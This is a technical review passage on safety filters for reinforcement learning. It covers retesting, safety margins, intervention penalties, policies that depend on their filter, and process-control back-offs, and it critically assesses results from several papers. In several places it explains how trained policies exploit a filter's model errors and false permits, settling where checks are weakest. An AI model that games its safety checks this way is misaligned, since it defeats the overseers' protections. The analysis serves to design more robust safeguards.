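One remedy is to test the filter again on the current policy's actions. In the band example, where the error rate on those actions is 6%, a sample of 50 independent actions has a 95% chance of including a false permit. A sample from the original test data would need about 3,000 cases for the same chance. But the new result applies only to the policy tested. If training continues, the policy may still find a gap later, as the Road Runner agent did.

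Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, show how retesting can fail even without a search for gaps. Their simulated car plans a path past a pedestrian. It predicts where the pedestrian will walk and stays at least a minimum distance plus a radius r from that predicted path. To set r by conformal prediction, they record many runs, measure how far the pedestrian strayed from the prediction in each, and choose a radius that covers about 90% of the runs. The resulting guarantee is valid for a new run if that run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

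The prediction doesn't account for the pedestrian moving away from the car. The car pushes the pedestrian away at a speed of 0.1 at a distance of 3 units and 0.5 at 1 unit. Suppose the car starts with a large radius. It stays far away and the pedestrian hardly reacts, so a small radius appears sufficient in the retest. The car then plans a path much closer to the pedestrian, who reacts more strongly and walks outside the new radius.

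In the simulation, the radius set by this simple retesting was meant to contain the pedestrian in 90% of runs. That share fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had settled. It also fell sharply when the radius was set once and never retested. Of these experiments, this one shows policy-induced shift most clearly, because the pedestrian followed the same rule throughout and only the car's plan changed. A pedestrian can leave the predicted area without being hit, so the near-zero figure is not a collision rate.

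Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance for the next change of plan. If q is the radius that the latest test supports, the next radius must be at least

q + κ|r_next − r|,

where κ limits how much a change in the radius can change the pedestrian's movements, through its effect on the car's plan. When the radius is shrinking, the smallest solution is

r_next = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

In a second experiment, a drone flew among five others, starting with a radius of 8 m and κ = 0.6. The first test supported a radius of 1.31 m, but the update rule set the next radius to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. By the fifth update, the radius had fallen to about 1 m. In the car experiment, the same rule kept the pedestrian within the radius at the intended rate while the radius shrank.

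The drone experiment provides less evidence about the danger of simple retesting, because every method avoided collisions in all test runs. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so they reacted little to the changes.

The allowance is reliable only if κ, which measures how strongly the surroundings can respond to a new policy, is accurate, and someone has to know κ or estimate it from data. The proof that the radius settles also requires κ to be below 1/3, although the drones' radius settled with κ at 0.6. A planner whose path changes smoothly with one number is a favourable case. A neural network can change its behaviour in many ways at once between two tests, and a limit that covers all of them may leave the policy very little room to improve.

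### Staying near known data

Engineers can also keep the policy from going where the filter lacks data. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) estimates how common each state and action is in the data, and permits an action only if the system can then remain in states the data covers well. This second condition matters because a common action, such as braking late, can still lead to states that are rare in the data. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) learns a barrier function that keeps the system among states like those in its data.

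Seo and colleagues tested a related idea on the block task, using a filter that learned only from successful runs and treated everything else as dangerous. With the Dreamer policy and standard blocks, 28% of runs failed, compared with 30% for the ordinary filter and 20% for their own filter, which also learned from failures. The researchers also caution that a model can be wrong in familiar situations.

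That caution applies to the band near the edge. The band holds 100 of the 10,000 test cases, so a method that checks only whether similar cases exist would treat it as familiar. Limiting the policy to familiar cases does not make it visit them as often as the tests did, so it could still spend 60% of its time in the band and face the 6% error rate.

A stricter requirement could forbid the whole band, and a milder one could widen the safety margin wherever data are scarce. Either would give the permitted region a new edge. If the unfamiliar states beyond that edge offer more reward, the best permitted policy will operate where data are as scarce as the rule allows.

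## What policies learn when trained behind a filter

A policy trained behind a filter can stay safe by proposing only safe actions, or by proposing unsafe ones and relying on the filter to correct them. The second approach may earn just as much reward in training. Dependence means that a trained policy can't behave safely or succeed without the filter.

A policy without dependence isn't necessarily far from danger. It may never need a correction and still run exactly along the edge.

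### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the car's policy plans how far from the wall it will brake. As before, the reward is 100 minus that distance, and the filter brakes at 25 m if the policy hasn't already. A plan to brake at 40 m earns 60, and a plan to brake at 25 m earns 75. A plan to brake at 10 m, or never to brake, also earns 75 because the filter brakes first.

Training moves a policy that starts at 40 m towards 25 m. It does not push a policy that starts at 10 m in either direction, because all the nearby plans get the same reward. Whether the trained car can brake by itself therefore depends partly on where its policy happened to start.

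A learning algorithm records the state, an action, the reward and the next state at each step. When a filter changes the policy's action, the designer has to choose whether to store the proposed action or the corrected one. If the designer stores the proposed action, the plan to brake at 10 m is credited with the 75 points that the filter's braking earned. If the designer stores the corrected action, the points are credited to braking at 25 m, and the data contain nothing about the plan to brake at 10 m.

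Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, explain that whether to store the proposed action or the filter's corrected action depends on the algorithm. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that its current policy didn't choose, so it can treat the filter as an expert and store the corrected action. An on-policy algorithm needs records of its own policy's choices, so it must store the proposed action.

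### What a penalty for interventions teaches

Designers can also deduct reward whenever the filter intervenes. Suppose the car loses α points for every metre by which the filter brakes earlier than planned. The plan to brake at 10 m now earns 75 − 15α, and for any positive α the best plan is to brake at exactly 25 m. The penalty removes the car's dependence on the filter, but the car still brakes at the edge of the permitted region.

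If the car can't control its braking point precisely, the penalty does create some distance. Planning to brake one metre earlier costs 1 point on runs where the car brakes before the filter does, and saves α points on runs where the filter would have stepped in. If q is the share of runs with an intervention, the two effects balance when

αq = 1 − q, so q = 1/(1 + α).

With α = 9, the best plan leads to an intervention on one run in ten. If the braking point varies with a standard deviation of 1 m, that means planning to brake at 26.3 m. With α = 99 the planned point is 27.3 m, still too late for the car with worn tyres, which needs 28.6 m. A car that controls its braking point to within 10 cm would plan to brake at about 25.2 m, even with α = 99. The distance the car learns to keep depends on its own imprecision, not on the error in the filter's model.

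An intervention penalty also never applies to a false permit, because the filter doesn't intervene. That is how the Road Runner agent could gain from the deaths its filter missed.

### Testing 880 agents with the filter on and off

Hamilton and colleagues ran the largest experiment on dependence on the filter. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, algorithm, filter and learning signal. They then ran each policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. The algorithms were PPO, which is on-policy, and SAC, which is off-policy.

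In the first task, the agent keeps a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. In the other two, a spacecraft moving in two or three dimensions starts 100 to 150 m from its target and must come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. The filter limits the spacecraft's speed to about 0.4 m/s at 100 m, and the limit falls as the craft gets closer. The agent earns reward for closing the distance, and later rewards count for less, so it earns more by arriving early.

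The table shows success rates for PPO agents with a backup filter that simulates each recovery before permitting an action. The training record attributed each outcome to the action the agent proposed.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
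| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, and that a penalty makes this less likely. The pendulum result follows from the task's reward, which is highest when the pendulum is upright and still, as far as possible from the limit on either side, so no forbidden policy would earn more. In docking, the reward favours speed, which the filter restricts.

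Even the pendulum agents became dependent on the filter when PPO stored the corrected action. Their average return was 851 out of 1,000 with the filter and 307 without it, and without it they typically failed after about 65 of the 200 steps. SAC agents that stored the corrected action earned about 985 with or without the filter, as expected of an off-policy algorithm. SAC agents rarely docked under any conditions, so the docking results provide little evidence about that algorithm.

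### How much of the drop is dependence?

The fall from 92% to 34% in 2D docking is not strong evidence on its own that training behind a filter creates dependence, because agents that never trained with a filter also did worse without one. Hamilton and colleagues tested agents that had trained with neither a filter nor a penalty, and these succeeded in 73% of runs with the filter and 27% without it. They had learned to fly fast because nothing discouraged it, and the filter slowed them down.

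Agents that trained without a filter but lost reward for breaking the speed limit succeeded in 91% of runs with the filter and 93% without it. The speeding penalty therefore seems to have mattered more than the presence of the filter. The filtered agents may have learned less from their penalty because it was much smaller. They lost only 0.001 per intervention, while the unfiltered agents lost at least 0.1 for each step above the speed limit. The penalised 2D agents still triggered about 108 interventions per episode, losing a total of 0.11 out of a return of about 2.

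The 3D agents may have had a stronger incentive to slow down. Those trained without a penalty had an average return of −33 with the filter on, although evaluation deducted only 0.001 per intervention. Only the deduction for speeding could make the return that low, so the craft must often have exceeded the limit despite the filter. If that deduction also applied while the penalised 3D agents trained, they had much more to gain from slowing down than the 2D agents did.

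Success rates can also hide an agent's dependence on the filter. With a different backup filter, which uses a precomputed formula for the safe states, unpenalised 2D agents succeeded in 85% of runs with the filter and 83% without it. But without the filter, they broke the speed limit on 155 of the 230 steps in an average episode. Penalised agents broke it about once in 703 steps and succeeded in 89% of runs. They were also slower, averaging 710 steps per episode with the filter on, compared with 349 for the unpenalised agents.

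Hamilton and colleagues say that dependence varies with the random seed, and cite the large standard deviations as evidence. The standard deviations of success rates don't support this claim, because a 34% success rate has a standard deviation of 0.47 whether every agent succeeds in about a third of its runs or about a third of the agents always succeed and the rest always fail.

### What switching the filter off doesn't measure

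A filter with a wrong model still corrects most unsafe actions, while switching the filter off removes all its corrections. The braking car shows how much the results of these two failures can differ.

| Policy | Filter off, good tyres | Filter on, worn tyres |
|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | Hits the wall at 20 m/s | Hits the wall at 7 m/s |
| Brakes at 25 m | Stops just at the wall | Hits the wall at 7 m/s |
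| Brakes at 35 m | Stops 10 m from the wall | Stops 6.4 m from the wall |

With the filter off, the car that never brakes fails the test, and the cars that brake at 25 m and 35 m pass. Of the two that pass, only the car that brakes at 35 m is safe when the filter's model is wrong. If the tyres are worn, for example, the car that brakes at 25 m has the same accident as the car that never brakes, even with the filter on.

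Passing the test does provide some assurance. If a policy proposes only safe actions, false permits can't cause harm, because the filter never receives an unsafe action to permit. But this assurance holds only under the conditions of the test. Researchers would have to leave the filter on and change the machine or its surroundings by a known amount to find out how a policy performs when the filter's model is wrong. Hamilton and colleagues list tests with noise in the environment and the observations as future work.

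### A drone and a larger penalty

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, a question Hamilton and colleagues had left open. A simulated drone had to follow a figure of eight, but its position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so perfect tracking would have violated them. The filter planned a safe sequence of commands for the next 20 steps and changed the drone's command as little as possible. The penalty was α times the squared size of the change. They ran PPO training five times for each setting, and the highest possible return was 250.

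| Penalty weight α | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

At a penalty weight of 1, the drone flew best with the filter and could barely follow the path without it. At a weight of 10, removing the filter didn't change the return. A researcher who had tried only the smaller weights would have concluded that penalties don't prevent dependence on the filter.

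The return does not measure safety, however. Without the filter, the policies at every weight broke the limits, though less often at higher weights. At a weight of 10, the drone could follow the path without the filter but still needed it to stay within bounds.

Policies trained behind the filter broke the limits on about 0.2% of training steps, compared with 67% to 83% for policies trained without it. They also needed far fewer steps to learn, although each step took about five times as long to compute.

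For a second experiment with a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies in a more realistic simulator, with noise and varying physics, where the filter worked less well. They had relaxed the filter's limits slightly so that it could always find a solution. The filter allowed for a model error of 0.05, but the largest error they had measured was 0.13. Policies broke the limits on 11.9% of training steps with a penalty weight of 0.1, 6.3% with a weight of 1, and 2.7% with a weight of 10.

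In the first experiment, by contrast, the weight made no difference to violations during training, because the filter caught almost everything. A penalty may therefore matter most when the filter is unreliable. The standard deviations across training runs were about as large as the averages, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### The case for leaving safety to the filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't consider dependence a problem as long as the filter stays on. The worn-tyre example partly supports them, since the car that never brakes did no worse than the one that brakes at 25 m. Dependence matters if the filter fails altogether, for example because its computer crashes.

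In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that if the filter is perfect, the best policy behind it earns as much as the best safe policy of any kind. The policy can therefore ignore safety during training without losing reward.

The theorem requires a filter that, in every state of the true safe set, replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. An action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in that set.

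The proof follows from this definition. Since every proposal ends up as a safe action and every safe action gets through, choosing the best proposal amounts to choosing the best safe action. In symbols, the highest achievable value V of a state s satisfies

V(s) = max over safe actions a of {r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]},

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The equation is the same with the filter as for a policy that avoids unsafe actions by itself. Because γ is below 1, it has only one solution, so the two values are equal. Any algorithm that reliably finds the best policy in ordinary problems also finds it behind the filter, as long as it still explores enough.

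The theorem has four assumptions, and a wrong model affects them differently:

- The states, actions, probabilities and rewards meet some technical conditions, and the true safe set is closed and not empty. Worn tyres don't change this.
- Every training episode starts in the true safe set. Designers who choose the starting states with the filter's model can get this wrong. A car that starts at 20 m/s, 26 m from the wall, looks safe to the filter, but with worn tyres nothing can save it.
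- The physics and the rewards stay the same over time, and the rewards are bounded. A constant error is compatible with this, but tyres that wear down during training are not.
- A perfect filter exists, stays the same over time and supervises every action. This is the assumption that necessarily fails when the model causes false permits or false refusals.

If the filter is fixed but wrong, most of the proof that filtering loses no reward still works with "permitted" in place of "safe". Choosing the best proposal then amounts to choosing the best permitted action, and some permitted actions are unsafe. If one of these leads to more reward than any safe alternative, the best policy behind the filter takes it, so good training produces a policy that takes full advantage of the filter's errors.

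The theorem also doesn't show that a policy learns to be safe, because it concerns the actions that the machine carries out after filtering. The car's policy of never braking is optimal by this standard. Oh and colleagues recommend deploying each policy with the filter it trained behind, and using the most permissive filter available. Using the most permissive filter maximises the reward, but a filter that permits everything in the true safe set leaves no room for model error.

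### Zero violations on Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning research. In the first, a small car had to reach a goal without touching pillars or walls. In the second, it had to drive fast round a circle inside a walled square. They used five random seeds and trained for 100,000 steps on the first task and 150,000 on the second.

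One was a backup filter that looked up to 100 steps ahead and permitted an action only if the car could then come to a stop safely. It allowed no violations in either task. Policies trained with it earned at least as much reward as those from two methods without a filter, and on the circle task they earned more and learned faster. These results counter the common objection that filtering during training must make the final policy worse.

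The zero-violation result depends on the simulated steps matching what the car then does, which is easy to arrange when the car is also simulated. The other filter relied on a neural network's estimate of how safe each state was. It allowed some violations, though fewer than either unfiltered method, and Oh and colleagues attribute them to errors in the network. They had tuned its threshold on these tasks for high return and few violations. The paper reports no tests with the filter removed or with a car that behaves differently from the model, so the experiments don't show how far from danger the policies had learned to stay.

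### Learning from accidents that the filter prevented

Other researchers want the policy to be safe after the filter is removed. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, base each intervention on an advantage function, which compares the risk of the proposed action with that of following the backup policy. If the proposed action is too much riskier, the backup policy takes over and the agent receives a penalty. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train the policy using these penalties.

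Safety guarantees can be proved for a policy both while it trains behind a filter and when it is deployed without one. The only loss of reward depends on how often the filter would have interrupted the true optimal policy. A filter that refuses many safe actions therefore lowers reward even after it is removed, because the policy has learned to avoid those actions. In experiments, agents violated few or no constraints during training, and the deployed policies reached high returns.

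Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, measure what would have happened without the filter. Their filter uses a safety index φ, a number that rises with danger. Whenever the filter replaces a proposed action a with a safer action a*, a simulator also works out where a would have led. The method, called S-3PO, then computes an imaginary cost:

φ(state after a) − φ(state after a*).

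Training maximises reward while keeping the highest imaginary cost in an episode at or below zero on average. The size of a correction can be a poor guide to danger, since a slight turn of the wheel may be enough to keep a car out of a ditch. In a task with four hazards, imaginary costs led to fewer violations than costs based on the size of the correction.

Sun and colleagues assume that the simulator is exact. If it were wrong, a false permit would have no imaginary cost, just as it incurs no intervention penalty. A policy can also meet the constraint while staying exactly at the edge of the permitted region. But in practice, S-3PO adds an allowance for errors in its own estimates at each update, which acts like a stricter limit.

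The table compares S-3PO with a policy that trained behind the same filter but received no cost signal. The robots had to reach goals while avoiding pillars or circular hazards on the ground. Each cell gives the figure for the policy without the cost signal, then for S-3PO.

| Robot and obstacles | Steps with an intervention | Cost per episode, filter on | Cost per episode, filter off | Reward, filter off |
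|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 8 pillars | 35% / 2.3% | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.69 / 0.01 | 2.62 / 2.03 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 34% / 3.4% | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.17 | 2.59 / 2.42 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 12% / 3.8% | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 2.58 / 2.60 |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 2.8% / 0.01% | 0.35 / 0.00 | 0.38 / 0.00 | 2.65 / 2.20 |
| Walker, 1 hazard | 3.2% / 3.2% | 0.21 / 0.27 | 0.35 / 0.34 | 2.64 / 2.61 |

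S-3PO needed far fewer interventions in four of the five tasks. It also usually reduced the cost measured without the filter, but that cost rose when there were eight hazards.

The results for Ant, a four-legged robot, are the most relevant to imperfect filters because the filter was on and still failed. The filter's guarantee covers robots that can always produce the acceleration and turn it commands, which a legged robot probably can't. With the filter alone, the cost was 0.35, barely below the 0.36 of an agent with no filter. With S-3PO and the same filter, the cost fell to zero and the robot almost never triggered an intervention. It had apparently learned to avoid situations the filter handled badly, which lowered its reward by 17%.

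On Walker, a two-legged robot, S-3PO instead triggered as many interventions as the policy without a cost signal, and its cost with the filter on was slightly higher. Each figure averages only two random seeds, and the two policies were trained with different algorithms, so the improvement on Ant may not be due to the imaginary cost alone.

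## How wide a safety margin must be and what it costs

A safety margin tightens a filter's limit to allow for errors in its model. The reward stays the same, so a policy that braked at the old limit learns to brake at the new one. The margin therefore has to cover the filter's errors at the new limit.

For the car with worn tyres, the filter's 25 m limit is 3.6 m too short. With a margin of 3.6 m, the policy learns to brake 28.6 m from the wall, and the car stops just in time, with no room for further error. If the tyres wear down until they can slow the car at only 6.5 m/s², it needs another 2.2 m to stop and hits the wall at 5.3 m/s.

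### Why a fixed margin can fail

The 3.6 m applies only at 20 m/s. At speed v, the filter underestimates the stopping distance by

v²/(2 × 7) − v²/(2 × 8) = v²/112,

which is 0.9 m at 10 m/s, 3.6 m at 20 m/s and 8.0 m at 30 m/s. At 30 m/s, a car with a fixed margin of 3.6 m starts braking 4.4 m too late and hits the wall at 7.9 m/s. That is a harder impact than the car suffered at 20 m/s with no margin at all. At 10 m/s, the same margin makes the car brake 2.7 m earlier than it needs to.

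If the policy is rewarded for fast laps and controls its own speed, training pushes it towards the speeds at which the fixed margin fails. Engineers who tested the margin only at 20 m/s would miss these failures.

A margin of v²/112 is wide enough at every speed, and engineers can add it by changing only the braking rate in the filter's model, from 8 to 7 m/s². But a margin that grows with v² only suits errors in the braking rate. If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, the car needs an extra 0.2v metres, which is 2 m at 10 m/s and 4 m at 20 m/s. A v² margin that is just wide enough at 20 m/s provides only 1 m at 10 m/s, so the slower car hits the wall. Engineers therefore need to know what causes an error as well as how large it was in their tests.

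### One attempt and many

If the filter's errors are unbiased and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ, a margin of 2.33σ keeps the chance of a violation at 1%. If σ is 1.5 m, the margin is 3.5 m.

Over many runs with independent errors, the chances add up, and 1% per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts. To keep the overall chance at 1% over n attempts, the chance per attempt can be at most

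1 − 0.99^(1/n),

or about 0.01% for 100 attempts. This takes a margin of 3.72σ, or 5.6 m. For 10,000 attempts the margin is 4.75σ, or 7.1 m. With normal errors, then, even a very large number of attempts calls for only a moderately wider margin.

If each car's error is the same on every run, a margin of 2.33σ protects 99% of cars however often they drive.

Choosing among many options has a similar effect to repeated attempts. Engineers would have to tighten the filter by about 2.3σ to reduce to 1% the warehouse robot's chance of finding a quick, unsafe route that passes. The slow, safe routes were only 1σ inside the old limit, so the tighter filter permits an average of two out of twenty. About one time in eight it permits none of them, and the robot can't make its delivery.

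### The price of a margin

For a small margin, the lost reward is roughly the Lagrange multiplier times the margin. The braking car's multiplier is 1, so with a margin of 3.6 m it loses 3.6 of its 75 points.

The multiplier measures only how fast the reward starts to fall as the margin widens. For the car with the comfort reward, the reward was highest when it braked at 40 m, but on ice its filter made it brake at 45 m, with a multiplier of 10. A margin of 1 m lowers that car's reward by 11 points. A margin of 5 m lowers it by 75 points, rather than the 50 obtained by multiplying 5 by 10, because the reward falls faster the further the car is from 40 m.

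On a dry road, where the same car already brakes at 40 m, a margin of up to 15 m does not reduce performance. Margins therefore sacrifice the least performance where the policy has no reason to approach the limit, which is also where they are least needed. When the policy has much to gain by approaching the limit, a margin sacrifices more performance, which gives engineers a reason to make it as thin as they can justify.

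### Weighing the price against the harm

If engineers can put a number on the harm of a violation, they can calculate the best margin. Let m be the margin in units of σ, λ the reward lost per σ of margin, and L the loss from a violation. The total to minimise on each run is

λm + L(1 − Φ(m)),

where 1 − Φ(m) is again the chance of a violation. The total is lowest where a little more margin costs exactly as much as it saves:

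λ = Lφ(m), so m = √(2 ln(L / (λ√(2π)))),

where φ is the normal density.

If each σ of margin reduces reward by 2 and each violation causes a loss of 10,000, the best margin is about 3.9σ. The car then gives up 7.8 points of reward on every run, and the remaining expected loss from violations is about 0.5. With a loss of 100 per violation, the best margin is about 2.4σ, so making a violation a hundred times worse adds only about 1.5σ. If the loss is below about 5, the best margin is zero.

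These results depend on the shape of the error distribution, especially its tail, which determines how often very large errors occur. The table compares the normal distribution with two others that have the same standard deviation but produce large errors more often.

| Distribution of errors | 1% chance in one attempt | 1% chance in 100 attempts | Best margin, loss of 100 | Best margin, loss of 10,000 |
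|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3σ | 3.7σ | 2.4σ | 3.9σ |
| Double exponential | 2.8σ | 6.0σ | 2.5σ | 5.8σ |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.6σ | 12.8σ | 2.2σ | 7.4σ |

The choice of distribution hardly matters for one attempt or a modest loss, but it matters a great deal for 100 attempts or a severe loss. Suppose engineers assume normal errors and set the margin at 3.9σ, but the errors follow the double exponential distribution. The chance of a violation is 0.2% instead of 0.005%, and the expected harm per run is 20 instead of 0.5.

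Engineers rarely have enough data to tell which distribution is right. If the errors are normal, engineers need about 20,000 independent measurements to expect even one error above 3.9σ. Those measurements also have to come from the states the trained policy visits, for the same reasons engineers have to retest a filter on the current policy.

### Tuning the margin by simulation

Chemical engineers call a margin a back-off. They can simulate the trained policy, count how often it breaks the limits and adjust the back-off based on that count, rather than assume a distribution.

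Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues did this in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (2020) for a simulated tank of cyanobacteria that produce phycocyanin, a natural colourant. At each step, the policy sets the light intensity and the inflow of nitrate. It earns reward for the concentration of product at the end of the batch, with a small deduction for changing the controls. The nitrate concentration has to stay below 800 mg per litre, and the product below 11 mg per gram of biomass. Training deducts reward whenever the policy crosses a tightened limit, rather than using a filter to block actions. The back-off therefore determines where those deductions begin.

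The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a policy with no back-off.
2. Simulate this policy 1,000 times with random starting conditions and model parameters. For each limit at each time step, set the initial back-off to the gap between the average run and a run near the worst end of the range.
3. Multiply the back-offs for each limit by a trial factor and retrain the policy.
4. Simulate the new policy and count the runs that stay within every limit from start to finish.
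5. Use the results so far to choose the next trial factors, and repeat from step 3 until the count matches the target.

The target in the first case study was 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs would stay within the limits. With 1,000 simulated runs, that allows at most two violations. Back-offs that are wider than necessary reduce reward, so the search moves away from them and brings the policy as close to the true limits as the target allows.

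The search took no more than 13 rounds in either case study. But repeated rounds weaken the stated confidence, because a policy that falls just short of the target has about a 1% chance of passing by luck. If 13 such policies are each tested on a fresh set of simulations, the chance that at least one passes is about 12%. Testing the chosen policy on a final set of simulations not used in tuning would avoid this problem.

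### What the back-offs cost

In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020) tuned back-offs for a different kind of learning algorithm. They trained one network to predict future reward and others to predict the worst future violation of each limit. The policy picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted violation plus the back-off is at most zero.

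The method's tests used the same pigment process and a simulated chemical reactor with a heat-releasing reaction. The reactor's temperature must stay below 420 K and its contents below 800 litres. The table shows the share of runs that broke at least one limit, with and without back-offs.

| Study and process | Allowed | Without back-off | With back-off | Product lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, known equations | 1% | 49% | 0% | 2% |
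| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, learned model | 5% | 76% | 3% | 11% |
| Pan and colleagues, pigment | 1% | 82% | 1% | 2% |
| Pan and colleagues, hot reactor | 10% | 44% | 9% | 22% |

In the pigment process with known equations, back-offs prevented nearly all violations and reduced the product by 2%. The hot reactor lost about ten times that share, even though its target allowed ten times as many violations. Pan and colleagues attribute the loss to the smaller region where the controller may operate. The reactor's loss may be larger because its temperature varies more from run to run, which would require a wider back-off, or because each degree of back-off reduces the product more. The paper doesn't separate these two causes.

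Both papers measure the lost product against the output of a policy that often broke the limits, so some of that product could only have been made by breaking them.

Pan and colleagues also tested nonlinear model predictive control, a standard industrial method that plans ahead with a model of the process. Their model used the average values of the uncertain parameters. They remark that such a controller satisfies its limits only on average, which loosely means that it breaks them half the time. It broke them in 53% of runs of the pigment process and 66% of runs of the hot reactor, roughly as expected when a controller plans right up to the limit.

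A process with several limits and many time steps also has more than one chance to violate a limit. In the pigment process, the learned policy without back-offs exceeded the nitrate limit in 77% of runs and the other limit in 24%. If these violations were independent, 83% of runs would break at least one limit, close to the 82% observed.

### When the simulator shares the error

A simulator may contain the same error as the filter. Suppose engineers tune the braking car's margin in a simulator that also uses a braking rate of 8 m/s². A policy that brakes at 25 m stops in time in every simulated run, so the engineers conclude that no margin is necessary. On the real road, the car with worn tyres hits the wall every time.

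Varying the braking rate in simulation helps only if the range includes the real value. If the simulated rate varies between 7.5 and 8.5 m/s², the car needs at most 26.7 m to stop, and a margin of 1.7 m prevents every simulated crash. The real car brakes less strongly than any simulated one, so it still hits the wall at 5.2 m/s. More simulated runs would make the estimate of the margin more precise but would not correct it.

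This problem may affect the second case study by Petsagkourakis and colleagues, where the policy was trained on a model learned from eight simulated batches. They don't state whether they measured the 3% violation rate on that model or on the equations that produced the data. If they measured it on the model, it doesn't show how often the policy would break the limits in the process itself.

In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers often test a policy on the same model they trained it on, and warn that reinforcement learning exploits that model's mathematical properties. Their method sets back-offs from the uncertainty in the model's predictions, and deducts reward when the policy enters regions where that uncertainty is high.

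They start from an inequality that holds for any error distribution with a known standard deviation. If ι is the allowed chance of breaking a limit, the back-off is

σ√((1 − ι)/ι).

For a 1% chance of violation, this margin is 9.95σ, more than four times the 2.33σ that normal errors would require. The researchers allowed a total violation chance of 0.1% over three limits, for which the formula gives about 55σ. Margins this wide make policies far too cautious, so the researchers multiplied them by factors between 0 and 1, which they tuned in simulation on the learned model. The final margin therefore depends on that model, and the inequality no longer guarantees that it is wide enough.

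The researchers tested the method on algae that produce lutein, another pigment. They fitted a Gaussian process to 32 simulated batches and trained the policy on it. They then ran the policy on the original equations, which stood in for the real plant, with parameters that varied from run to run. The policy stayed within all the limits in 500 runs on the learned model and 500 on the equations.

The best fixed sequence of controls, calculated for the average parameters, scored about 16.7 on the process objective, against 15.2 for the learned policy, but stayed within the limits in only 5% to 7% of runs. The back-offs therefore lowered the objective by about 8%. Model predictive control did worse than the learned policy on both measures, scoring 11.6 and staying within the limits in 15% of runs, mainly because it often came so close to a limit that it couldn't find any acceptable controls.

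This is better evidence than a test on the training model alone, but it covers only a small model error, because the learned model predicted the process almost perfectly in the region where the policy operated. The 500 runs without a violation also rule out only violation rates above 0.6% (with 95% confidence), whereas the target was 0.1%.

The model's uncertainty also reflects only what its data contain. A Gaussian process fitted to data from cars with good tyres would predict their stopping distances with little uncertainty and give the car with worn tyres the same narrow margin.

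### Margins that follow the uncertainty

A margin of kσ(s, a) scales with the model's uncertainty σ about action a in state s, so it is wider where data are scarcer. It gives up less reward than a single margin wide enough for the least-known region, and it can shrink as data accumulate.

A limit on expected cost can have the same kind of margin. The coin-tossing policy from an earlier example had a cost of 6 in 80% of episodes and 26 in the rest, for an average of 10. Its cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 8, so the average of n test episodes has a standard error of 8/√n. To be 99% confident that the true average is within the limit of 10, engineers can require that

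measured average + 2.33 × 8/√n ≤ 10.

The left-hand side is a pessimistic bound on the cost. With 100 test episodes, the margin is about 1.9 units of cost. Each unit of allowed cost was worth 2 points of reward in that example, so the margin lowers reward by about 3.7 points. With 400 episodes, that loss is halved. More testing lets the policy earn more reward at the same level of confidence, but it can't reveal a harm that the cost signal leaves out.

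When several neural networks estimate the cost, their disagreement can set the margin, but the bound is only as reliable as that estimate of uncertainty. Suppose the margin is 2.33 times the estimated σ, but the estimate is half the true value in one region in ten. The chance of a false permit at the edge is 12% in those regions and 1% elsewhere, or 2.1% on average. A policy that gets more reward where the margin is thin will settle in the 12% regions.

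### A filter that loosens as it learns

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) built a filter whose permitted region grows with the data. Like Seo and colleagues' filter, their method, Dyna-SAuR, measures uncertainty by how much several networks disagree when predicting how the machine moves. It counts a prediction as certain if the disagreement is below a threshold. The filter learns entirely in runs simulated by these networks. It earns 1 point for each step that is both safe and certain. If a step is unsafe or uncertain, the filter receives a large penalty and the run ends.

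On its own, this reward would favour a filter that blocks almost everything. The researchers therefore also penalise the filter for being restrictive, so it learns to permit as much as it can without leaving the safe and certain region. The control policy then trains behind the filter and gathers new data from the real environment. Retraining the networks on the larger data set expands the certain region, so the next filter permits more.

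One of the two test tasks takes the policy to the edge, because a cart balancing a pole has to reach a goal at the physical limit of its track without going past it. In the other, a simulated two-legged robot has to walk without violating safety constraints. All methods started with the same amount of initial experience. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds and counted every failure during training.

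Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three methods it was compared with. On the cart task, it failed at most once per seed. Among the safe methods, it had the highest return on the cart task and about the same return as the best one on the walking task. A method with no safety mechanism had a higher return on both tasks.

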